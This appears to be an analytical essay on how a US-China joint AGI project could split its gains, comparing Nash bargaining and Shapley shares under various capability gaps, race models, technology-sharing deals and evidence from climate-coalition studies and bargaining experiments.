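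Months can be converted into a difference in ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. This length now doubles about every 3.6 months, so

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months / 3.6)

A lag of 7.2 months is two doublings, or a fourfold difference. The best public models reach about 27 hours, so on this trend a model 7.2 months behind would reach just under seven hours.

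| Lag | Ratio at today's pace | Ratio at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7.2 months | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.2 |

The last column matters because progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a finding by the evaluator METR that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. China could therefore have stayed the same number of months behind and still fallen further behind in ability.

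Even a perfect measure of today's gap wouldn't give the laggard's solo value, because the gap might change if talks failed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

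If that's right, and the American government managed to cut off this supply, China's solo value would fall well below what a seven-month lag suggests. Chinese developers would have to make up the difference with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. But nobody has shown how much of China's progress would survive a cut-off, or that the United States could enforce one.

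### What would a race be worth?

Turning a lead into a payoff requires a model of the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or pause to make it safe. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and other resources.
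- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. It is relative to the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The higher it is, the less a lead helps.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

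P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state improves its odds of winning by racing while the other pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and it causes no catastrophe.

The model has four kinds of outcome. In "preemption", both states race. In "trust", each would pause if it expected the other to, and race otherwise. In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "safe harmony", both pause. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas give the following ranges for C:

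| Leader's chance of winning, P | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 80% | below 2.9 | none | 2.9–3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | none | 1.0–3.7 | above 3.7 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning will pause while the laggard races once a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win is good, even though this cuts its chance of winning to 67%. The laggard needs a much stronger reason to pause, because it would then be almost certain to lose.

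If both states race, the leader's payoff is

0.85 × [P + (1 − P)(1 − W)] − 0.15 × C

and the laggard's is the same with P and 1 − P swapped. With P at 80%, W at 1 and C at 2, the leader gets 0.38 and the laggard −0.13. If losing control cost nothing, they would get 0.68 and 0.17. The cost lowers both payoffs by 0.30, so the leader is 0.51 ahead either way. When two states divide a fixed total that transfers like money, their split under Nash bargaining depends only on this difference. A worse catastrophe therefore gives both states more reason to make a deal, but doesn't change who gets what.

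The difference does depend on the winner's advantage. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, the loser would keep more of the benefits, and the difference would shrink to 0.36. For a laggard arguing over shares, how badly the loser fares matters more than how bad a shared disaster would be.

### When failure has more than one possible outcome

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, uses a simpler model in which two identical states choose between cautious and accelerated development. Whichever builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the cautious state builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

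Accelerating while the other state is cautious therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. If c is 10, each state accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do. Each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, caution is stable as long as each state trusts the other to be cautious, and each gets 60. Without that trust, both accelerate and each gets 30.

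So with a high cost, the model gives two possible disagreement payoffs, depending on whether the states trust each other. A breakdown in talks could easily destroy that trust. Since the states are identical, both rules would still divide a project worth 100 into 50 each, but joining would be worthwhile only if the alternative was 30 each.

In a repeated version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the states earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose c is 10 and each state commits to one strategy. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable only if, before AGI arrives, it earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, the required difference rises to 6, so if talks fail, restraint is harder to rely on when AGI seems closer.

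Failed talks could also lead to mutual sabotage, which would be worse than a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable, though shared existential risk can create conditions for cooperation. Sabotage would lower the solo values of both the leader and the laggard. Under Nash's theory of chosen threats, preparing for sabotage could change the shares even if neither state carried it out.

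Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a severe catastrophe may not stop a race. In Tan's model, a race is already under way, and if a state waits, its rival deploys AGI and the state suffers any resulting disaster anyway. Because the harm to the state is the same whether it deploys or waits, that harm does not affect its decision. A larger potential disaster even widens the range of conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss.

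Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses and then wins causes no catastrophe. Tan's starting point looks closer to the present, since American and Chinese developers are already competing. But Tan's assumption that waiting avoids none of the danger seems too strong, because a rival under less pressure might spend longer on testing.

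Tan also finds that sharing the winner's prize makes states less eager to deploy first, and a joint project would share it. If members expected to keep their shares after a later breakdown, the division would make that breakdown less dangerous, although it would be hard to enforce payments between states that had just fallen out.

### Would a state with an 80% chance of winning sign?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on a security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip was doing or block forbidden uses. They value the agreement at 1 for each state and set the payoffs from losing a race and from a catastrophe at 0. A state that breaks away can expect

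value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state does better in the agreement than in a race as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. A state with an 80% chance can expect 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse to sign. It would sign if the chance of catastrophe rose above 16.7%, or if winning were worth less than 1.39.

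Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could also offer concessions. In this example, a concession worth just over 0.08 would be enough to persuade the leader, and the laggard would still do much better than the 0.27 it could expect from a race. Nash bargaining would require a much larger concession. If value transfers one to one, the agreement is worth 2 in total and creates a surplus of 0.65. Each state gets half of that surplus on top of what it could expect from a race, so the leader gets 1.41 and the laggard 0.59, or about 70% and 30%.

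Their formula also implies that no state would break away if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. They give the limit as 1/1.5, or 67%, which doesn't follow from their own condition. With the lower limit, agreements look considerably easier to sustain.

A more serious problem is that the model treats defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, though the paper acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is less terrible than the model assumes, racing becomes more attractive, especially for the laggard, which is more likely to be defeated.

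### Which payoffs rest on evidence?

| Model | Drawn from surveys | Assumed or left as symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% chance of catastrophe from racing | Gap, winner's advantage, cost of losing control, uncertainty |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing | Payoffs for coming first and second, shared cost, odds |
| Tan | Nothing | Size of the disaster, payoff near zero for coming second |
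| Aarne and Petrie | Roughly, the 10% chance of catastrophe | Value of winning at 1.5, defeat and catastrophe at 0 |

Even the survey figures are rough. Both rely on the same 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. Roussel and colleagues choose 15% partly because between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Aarne and Petrie start from the survey's median of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction and raise it because an uncoordinated race would probably be more dangerous. The researchers were estimating the overall risk from AI, not the risk if talks failed.

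The models differ most on what the loser gets. Abraham and colleagues assume that it gains something, because it can still adopt the winner's AGI. Tan puts its payoff near zero, and Aarne and Petrie consider defeat as bad as a catastrophe. Nobody has estimated this payoff, though it affects the laggard's share more than whether the laggard is six or eight months behind. Nor has anyone worked out how a lead in months changes the odds of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an 80% chance of winning could reflect a large lead in an uncertain race or a small lead in a predictable one.

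### Two ways for failure to hurt

The wide-gap example shows how much these unknown payoffs matter. Zero is each state's position if nobody built AGI, and the total stays at 100 with the pair values unchanged. In one variant, failed talks hurt only the followers. The leader still gets 60, but the laggard gets −15 and the partner −10, because the leader could dominate both.

In the other variant, failure also endangers the leader, so its solo value falls to 20 while the followers' payoffs stay the same. This is close to Aarne and Petrie's assumption that defeat is already as bad as catastrophe, so the likely winner has the most to lose from a disaster.

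| | Solo values | Shapley shares | Nash shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wide gap | 60, 5, 0 | 74.2, 11.7, 14.2 | 71.7, 16.7, 11.7 |
| Failure hurts only the followers | 60, −15, −10 | 79.2, 6.7, 14.2 | 81.7, 6.7, 11.7 |
| Failure also endangers the leader | 20, −15, −10 | 65.8, 13.3, 20.8 | 55.0, 20.0, 25.0 |

Each list gives the leader first, then the laggard and the partner.

If failure hurts only the followers, the leader gains and the laggard pays for it. The partner's share stays the same even though its solo value falls by 10. What counts under both rules is how a state's loss compares with the average loss, which is also 10 here. If only solo values change, then

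change in Nash share = change in own solo value − average change

The Shapley share changes by half as much, because the Shapley value counts a state's solo value only when that state joins first, while Nash bargaining subtracts it in full before dividing the surplus.

The formula also shows that a disaster that lowered every state's payoff by the same amount if talks failed would leave the shares unchanged under both rules. Danger to the leader changes them here only because it lowers the leader's payoff by another 40 and doesn't lower the others' any further. This reduces the leader's Nash share by 26.7 and its Shapley share by 13.3. A leader with much more to lose than its rivals has a weak bargaining position, no matter how good its technology is.

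Leaving the pair values unchanged may be wrong, because if the leader and the partner formed a club, the laggard would still be racing against them, and the danger might be just as great. Suppose only a deal that includes both the leader and the laggard ends the race. The leader and the partner would then lose as much together as they would separately, a total of 50, which lowers their joint value from 85 to 35. By the same reasoning, the joint value of the laggard and the partner falls from 15 to −15. The joint value of the leader and the laggard stays at 75.

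| State | Shapley, pair values unchanged | Shapley, race continues without the leader-laggard deal | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 65.8 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| Laggard | 13.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Partner | 20.8 | 7.5 | 25.0 |

The laggard's Shapley share almost doubles, because its joining now helps end the race as well as adding compute and researchers. The partner's share falls by nearly two-thirds, since it can't end the race with either of the others. Nash bargaining ignores the pair values, so its shares stay the same. New information about solo programs changes the Nash shares more than the Shapley shares, but new information about who must sign for a race to stop can change the Shapley shares just as much.

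### Changing the payoffs before talks begin

Export controls on chips are the most direct way for a leader to lower a laggard's solo value. Suppose tighter controls lower it by 6 and leave the leader's solo value unchanged. The leader's share rises by 2 under Nash bargaining and by 1 under the Shapley value. If lost sales or retaliation also lowered the leader's solo value, its share would rise only if the laggard's solo value fell by more than twice as much as the leader's. This holds under both rules as long as only solo values change.

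Controls would probably also reduce what the laggard and the partner could achieve together. If that pair's value fell by 6 too, the leader would gain 3 under the Shapley value, compared with 2 under Nash bargaining. Shapley shares would therefore still give the leader a reason to keep chips from a rival before negotiating with it.

A state could instead spend money to raise its own solo value. Say the leader can raise it by 6 with a rushed build-up that costs 3 and adds nothing to the joint project. The leader would gain 4 from this under Nash bargaining, so it would go ahead, but only 2 under the Shapley value, which is less than the cost. Under Nash bargaining, the laggard has the same incentive if it can do the same. If both build up, each spends 3 to gain only 2, and the partner loses 4. The two rivals would be better off if neither built up, but each does better by building up, whatever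 the other does. Bargaining over a project to end the race could therefore speed up the race beforehand.

A build-up would be less wasteful if the joint project could use the results, such as new data centres. But rushing could make an accident more likely, which would lower the leader's disagreement payoff and undo some of the advantage.

It is easier for a state to exaggerate its solo program than to improve it. In the variant where failure endangers the leader, the leader could raise its Nash share from 55 to 81.7 by convincing the others that it would be safe. It therefore has a reason to play down the risks of AI in public, perhaps including risks it worries about in private. The laggard has a reason to stress how dangerous a race would be for the leader and to insist that it could itself cope with losing.

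Statements about the capability gap need similar caution. A Chinese negotiator who wants credit for a strong solo program could cite the figure of 3%, and an American who wants to discount that program could cite the House Homeland Security Committee's finding about extracted capabilities. Neither claim was made for negotiations over a joint project, though, and domestic politics can create the opposite incentive, since American officials who want tighter export controls may benefit from describing China as close behind.

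A leader that tries to prove its program is strong risks revealing information that would help the laggard catch up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. States could similarly let inspectors see each program and announce only an agreed solo value. But the laggard would have to accept a number it couldn't check. The inspectors might also struggle to settle on one, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence even with access to it.

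## Which rule would a leader accept, and which a laggard?

It seems natural to expect the leader to want Nash bargaining and the laggard to want the Shapley value. Nash bargaining starts from what each state could get without a deal, and the leader could get the most. The Shapley value pays a state for what it adds to the others, which sounds better for a state that can't achieve much alone. But in most of the cases so far, the leader does better under the Shapley value. The table gives the rule that each state prefers and how many points more it gets, out of a total of 100:

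| Case | Leader | Laggard | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Wide gap | Shapley, by 2.5 | Nash, by 5.0 | Shapley, by 2.5 |
| Very wide gap | Shapley, by 0.7 | Nash, by 1.3 | Shapley, by 0.7 |
| Wide gap, partner's resources suit the laggard best | Nash, by 5.0 | Shapley, by 2.5 | Shapley, by 2.5 |
| Wide gap, failure hurts only the followers | Nash, by 2.5 | No difference | Shapley, by 2.5 |
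| Wide gap, failure endangers everyone | Shapley, by 10.8 | Nash, by 6.7 | Nash, by 4.2 |
| The same, but the race ends only if leader and laggard both sign | Shapley, by 12.5 | Shapley, by 5.0 | Nash, by 17.5 |

The leader prefers Nash bargaining when twice the surplus of the laggard and the partner exceeds the combined surplus of its own two pairs.

Danger can change the leader's preference in either direction. If failure hurts only the followers, they can rescue each other by teaming up, so their pair has a surplus of 40. The leader's pairs with each follower have surpluses of 30 and 35. The leader prefers Nash bargaining because twice the followers' surplus, 80, is more than the 65 its own pairs have in total. If failure also endangers the leader, either follower can rescue it, and its pairs' surpluses rise to 70 and 75. The leader then prefers the Shapley value by a wide margin, because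 its fear of failure would greatly reduce its share under Nash bargaining.

The rule a leader argues for might therefore reveal something about its beliefs. If its negotiators say it has nothing to fear from failed talks but insist on the Shapley value, the others may suspect it is more worried than it admits. They couldn't be sure, though, because even the leader in the original wide-gap example prefers the Shapley value.

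### What the laggard can hold out for

In the wide-gap case, the laggard adds only 15 to the project, so it can safely demand at most 15. If it insisted on its Nash share of 16.7, the other two would leave it out, and it would get 5. So it can gain at most 3.3 by holding out for more than its Shapley share.

The same limit applies when failure endangers everyone, as long as the leader and the partner could escape the danger by forming a club without the laggard. The laggard still adds only 15, less than the 20 Nash bargaining would give it. But if the race continues until the laggard signs, the club is worth only 35 and the laggard adds 65, so the others would lose far more by excluding it than by conceding a few points. Showing that the race can't stop without it would therefore help the laggard more than winning the argument over rules, because it would nearly double the laggard's Shapley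 share and make its Nash share safe to demand.

### Keeping a promise as the gap widens

An agreement on shares would have to last for years, and the capability gap could change in that time. Suppose the states sign at the narrow gap and agree on 46.7 for the leader, 36.7 for the laggard and 16.7 for the partner. If the gap then widens, the two rules would give the laggard only 11.7 or 16.7. The leader could by then make 60 alone, more than the 46.7 it agreed to, so its threat to leave would be credible.

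When it signs, the laggard should expect the leader to reopen the deal as soon as it can. Suppose half of the project's gains arrive while the gap is narrow and half after it has widened and the deal has been reopened. The laggard gets 18.3 from the first half and between 5.8 and 8.3 from the second, for a total of 24.2 to 26.7 instead of 36.7. To be sure of 36.7 overall, it would have to take around 60% of the early gains. The leader would hesitate to agree to that, because the laggard could spend the money on its own program.

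How much this matters depends partly on whether a lead in AGI lasts. A RAND report describes one view that early advantages tend to erode as rivals invest and imitate, and another that AGI may let a leader stay ahead permanently. A leader that expects its rivals to catch up has a reason to keep its promises, because it may need their cooperation again. That reason is weaker for a leader that expects to stay ahead permanently, since it may never need their cooperation after breaking a promise.

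Members can renegotiate a treaty without breaching it, as Intelsat's did when they revised their founding terms. A treaty could schedule renegotiation by requiring the shares to be recalculated every year. That would remove the surprise, but the laggard would still lose most of its share if it fell behind. It might then refuse to stop its own program, and stopping may be the main thing the leader wants from it.

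### Sharing technology instead of paying cash

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can sometimes solve this problem by sharing technology. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees a similar exchange. States give up nuclear weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

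Paying the laggard cash every year to stay out of the race can fail because the leader keeps improving while the laggard stands still. On METR's trend in task length, a laggard that stopped for a year would fall behind by a further factor of ten. Its threat to resume racing weakens every year, and so does the leader's reason to pay. Once the laggard has no chance of catching up, the leader can stop paying.

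The laggard can predict this, so it would do better to restart its program shortly before the payments end, while it still has some chance of winning. The leader can predict that too and would stop paying even earlier. If both reason backwards like this, the deal may collapse before anyone signs it. Cash could still work if the laggard expected the payments to continue for long enough, or if an outside body could enforce them, but no one can currently enforce payments on the United States or China.

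If the leader shares discoveries as it makes them, the laggard stays about the same distance behind and can still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. In the three-state example, the gap would stay narrow, so either rule would still give the laggard about 36.7. Stafford and Trager find that such deals don't require either side to monitor the other perfectly, which helps when both programs are secret.

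They also find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A much simpler model than theirs can illustrate this. Suppose winning a race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, but racing also costs each state 5 in expected accidents. The leader can avoid a race by sharing technology that is worth 20 to the laggard and costs the leader 20 in lost advantage:

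| Laggard's chance of winning | Leader gets from racing | Leader gets from the deal | Laggard gets from racing | Laggard gets from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 80 | 5 | 20 | Leader refuses |
| 20% | 75 | 80 | 15 | 20 | Both accept |
| 30% | 65 | 80 | 25 | 20 | Laggard refuses |

Both states accept if the laggard's chance of winning a race is between 15% and 25%. Below that range, the leader is too unlikely to lose a race to accept, and above it, the laggard is too likely to win one. If each state's loss from accidents is 15 instead of 5, the range widens to between 5% and 35%. The range is limited because the leader offers a fixed package of technology. A leader that could reliably promise any amount could find an acceptable deal however far behind the laggard was, by offering less to a weak laggard and more to a strong one.

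Yotov (2025) finds a similar obstacle in a model where countries divide their effort between producing goods and arming themselves. The leader is more likely to block transfers when the initial gap is larger or when countries' output is less secure. Chip controls could therefore make a deal easier or harder to reach. In the example above, the laggard becomes willing to sign if controls cut its chance of winning from 30% to 20%, but the leader stops being willing if they cut it from 20% to 10%.

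Sharing the technology may also help the laggard do what it promised not to do. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) notes that critics of the nuclear exchange argue that sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have developed. The problem could be worse for AI, because separating a safe part of a general-purpose model from a dangerous part is probably harder than separating a reactor from a bomb.

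Safety technology is easier for a leader to share. Trager gives the example of a lock that the United States developed to prevent the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons and shared with the Soviet Union. But such a lock doesn't help a laggard keep up, so the technology that a leader would find easiest to share may do the least to keep the deal in force.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

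States could instead settle their shares before it is clear who will pull ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insurance, which people have to buy before their house burns down. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Or they could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

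Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A guaranteed 100 units would then be as good as the gamble. The even split gives each country 50 times that. The same assumptions show what happens as one country pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the laggard would accept | Left to bargain over |
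|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is always better for both countries than no deal, but there is less to gain from it as the winner becomes easier to predict. Forethought calculates that an even split would suit both countries if neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. A strong leader might not settle for half, though, because Nash bargaining would give a country with an 80% chance of winning a share of about 78%.

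These results, and therefore the case for early deals, depend heavily on whether governments are assumed to prefer half of everything to an even chance of all of it. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would consider the 50-50 gamble worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the 5,000 from an even split, so it would have no reason to sign unless it feared the race. A government that wants to rule the world might prefer the gamble to any equal division.

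Uncertainty may also make the talks easier. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI developers don't know how a particular arrangement would affect them in the long run, but can see clearly that conflict would be bad. They therefore have less reason to fight over terms than better-informed successors would. Torges is writing about agreements that keep AI systems from clashing, but the argument also applies to states that don't yet know who will lead.

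In the three-state example, uncertainty about which rival will lead makes both rivals prefer the same rule, at the partner's expense. Suppose each rival thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard at the wide gap. Each would average 44.2 points under Nash bargaining and 42.9 under the Shapley value, so both would choose Nash bargaining. Because the total is fixed, the 2.5 points they gain between them come from the partner, which already knows its role. If failure endangered everyone, the rivals would choose the Shapley value and the partner would lose 4.2 points.

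A US-China agreement to share nearly all future resources would affect every other country, which weakens Forethought's argument that early deals benefit everyone who signs and harm nobody else. Forethought has a stronger argument for such a deal, which is that a future with two powers would leave more room for different values than one controlled by a single power.

Forethought also recognises that early deals have drawbacks. The states would make lasting commitments before they had time to think carefully about what they wanted, and they would rely on untested methods of enforcement. Once one of them became confident that it could take most of the resources, it would have a strong reason to break the deal, because sanctions and a damaged reputation wouldn't matter much after it had won.

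As one remedy, Forethought considers having both powers grow in proportion, so that neither can gain a decisive advantage from a single breach. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and cares about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other. Like technology sharing, this approach works by protecting the weaker side's ability to respond.

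More modest deals could expire after a set time or cover only some resources. That would limit the damage from a bad agreement but leave the laggard exposed once it ended. Forethought considers deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the hardest to achieve.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Even states that want a deal and trust each other to keep it may disagree about what's fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a game in which two players must choose the same plan or get nothing:

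| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose plan B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Both choose plan S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| They toss a coin and follow it | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose different plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who wants the largest total will choose plan B, and one who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose plan S. A player who follows Nash bargaining will choose the coin toss, because it gives the largest product of expected payoffs. Each choice has a respectable principle behind it, but if the players insist on different choices, both get nothing.

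If one plan gave the two players payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial principle would recommend choosing between the plans with a fair coin. Disagreement over principles starts when the players' situations differ, as they do for a leader and a laggard.

Stastny and colleagues also trained AI agents to play games of this kind. Agents that followed a single norm often failed to cooperate with agents that followed another, while agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more. But an agent that will accept any reasonable norm gives the other side a reason to insist on its own favourite. A government that announced it would accept either rule could expect the other side to insist on the one it preferred.

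In the wide-gap example, suppose each state insists on the rule that gives it more. The leader demands 74.2, the laggard 16.7 and the partner 14.2, which adds up to 105, only 5 more than there is to divide. If the talks fail, they lose a surplus of 35. When failure endangers everyone, their demands add up to 110.8 and they stand to lose 105. A state may still refuse an unfair offer to show that others can't exploit it, even though risking so much over so little looks irrational. Torges points out that such commitments can lead to conflict even between highly intelligent parties.

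People differ in what they consider fair. Torges cites a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42–48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies.

Governments disagree about why they should share the benefits of AI. Clare and colleagues contrast the UN's AI Advisory Body, which appeals to sustainable development and self-determination, with Trump administration officials who want to spread American AI to counter rivals' influence. Someone whose goal is development would probably object to a rule that gives nothing to a state with nothing to contribute, though someone focused on strategic competition might not.

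An obvious compromise is to average the two rules, which at the wide gap would give the leader 72.9, the laggard 14.2 and the partner 12.9. Unlike under pure Nash bargaining, the laggard would get less than the 15 it adds, so the other two would have no reason to leave it out. This holds as long as Nash bargaining makes up no more than two-thirds of the mixture. If failure endangers everyone, but the leader and the partner could still form a safe club, the limit falls to a quarter, so an equal mixture would give the laggard too much.

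The states could also toss a coin to choose one of the two rules. Each state's expected share would be the same as if they averaged the two rules' shares, but averaging would be safer because the leader and the partner would have a reason to exclude the laggard if the toss selected Nash bargaining.

States that adopt a mixed rule still have to agree on the weights, so they can still argue about fairness. Torges similarly argues that every bargaining principle favours someone, so choosing one is itself a bargaining problem. But the disagreement over weights may be smaller. At the wide gap, moving from an equal mixture to a 60-40 one would change the laggard's share by only half a point, and the states might rather give up half a point than keep negotiating.

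### What climate models found

Economists have compared the two rules in models of climate agreements, where countries also differ in what they contribute and stand to gain. Botteon and Carraro (1997), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, divided much of the world into five regions, each of which decides whether to sign an agreement to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A group of signatories is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

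| Rule | Stable group | Total cost to all five regions | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | US-Canada, India-China | 858,070 | 3,972 |
| Nash | European Union, India-China | 859,270 | 3,981 |
| Nash | Japan, Eastern Europe-Russia, India-China | 854,465 | 3,905 |
| Shapley | US-Canada, Eastern Europe-Russia, India-China | 822,416 | 3,623 |

Costs, including climate damage and the expense of cutting emissions, are 3.8% lower with the Shapley group than with the best Nash group, and every region is better off. Members also have a stronger incentive to stay in the Shapley group. Each would lose at least 4,757 by leaving, while Japan would lose only 21 by leaving its group under Nash bargaining.

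The Shapley group could also grow, because its members could afford to pay Japan, the European Union or both to join, and the larger group would be stable. Under Nash bargaining, the three-member group could expand only if at least one region committed to staying in.

Some of the difference may come from how the model sets emissions rather than how it divides the gains. Under the Nash rule, members choose emissions that maximise the product of their gains, which doesn't necessarily minimise their total costs. The results are also sensitive to carbon leakage, the rise in outsiders' emissions caused by members' cuts. If Japan's leakage rises from 1% to 5%, both rules produce a stable group of four. If the European Union's also rises, from 7% to 15%, all five regions sign under either rule.

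Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, modelled five imaginary countries. No group of them is stable under the Shapley value, but under Nash bargaining one group of three is stable and achieves 30% of the possible gain from cooperation. Colmer chose the countries' costs and benefits by searching random values for cases where the Shapley value fails, so this example doesn't show how often it fails.

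Another rule did better than both. It first gives each member what that member would get by leaving while the others stayed together, then divides the rest. The rule supported a stable group of four countries and achieved 76% of the possible gain.

Yu, van Ierland and colleagues (2017), in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with 12 world regions. Under ordinary Nash bargaining with equal weights, only three groups were stable, each with three members. When members were also guaranteed what they could get by leaving, more than 190 groups were stable, with up to six members. In these climate models, this guarantee seems to matter more than the choice between the two original rules.

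Yu and colleagues also tried giving regions different bargaining weights. When they based the weights on the size of each region's economy, a stable group of four formed that included the United States and China, and total gains were about 27% higher than in the best group with equal weights. Giving a powerful state a larger share can therefore help the others if it gets that state to join. But the United States would have preferred a different set of the weights they tried, under which it could stay out and benefit from everyone else's cuts.

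The comparison with AGI fails here. A country outside a climate agreement enjoys a cooler planet without paying for it, and its advantage grows as more countries sign, so the main difficulty is persuading countries to stay in. A state outside an AGI project, by contrast, would probably get little of the project's revenue and could become less secure as the project grew. Colmer also assumes that any country may join, since more members mean less warming, but the members of an AGI project would have good reasons to keep some states out.

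The rule that works best in Colmer's model could therefore hurt an AGI laggard. It first gives each country what it would get outside the climate agreement, then divides the rest equally, so a country that would do well outside gets a larger share. If leaving an AGI project would reduce the laggard's payoff to −15 and the partner's to −10, while the leader could still get 60, this rule would give the laggard only 6.7, less than its share under either rule in the original wide-gap example.

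Safety is closer to the climate case. If a joint project ended a dangerous race, states outside it would be safer too, even if they had contributed nothing. A potential partner with cheap electricity might therefore prefer to stay out, benefit from the added safety and sell electricity to the project at the market price. The laggard couldn't free-ride while it had a serious program of its own, because the race would continue until it stopped that program.

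## Do people and governments divide as either rule predicts?

Neither rule consistently predicts well how people divide gains in experiments. Experimenters tell volunteers what every coalition is worth, let them bargain for real money and compare the results with the rules. People lean towards equal division, and how they can talk to each other may matter as much as what they contribute. Climate modellers instead assume that countries divide their gains by a rule and then calculate what follows.

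### Bargaining with a player nobody can replace

Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, had 144 students in Zurich divide 100 points in groups of three, with each point worth 0.6 Swiss francs. The groups had five minutes and a shared chat in which they could write whatever they liked. One player was indispensable, because the other two could make nothing without that player. Nobody could make anything alone. All three together could make 100, but the value of a deal between the indispensable player and just one of the others varied:

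| Value of a two-player deal | Shapley | Nash | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 34 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 35 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 41 |

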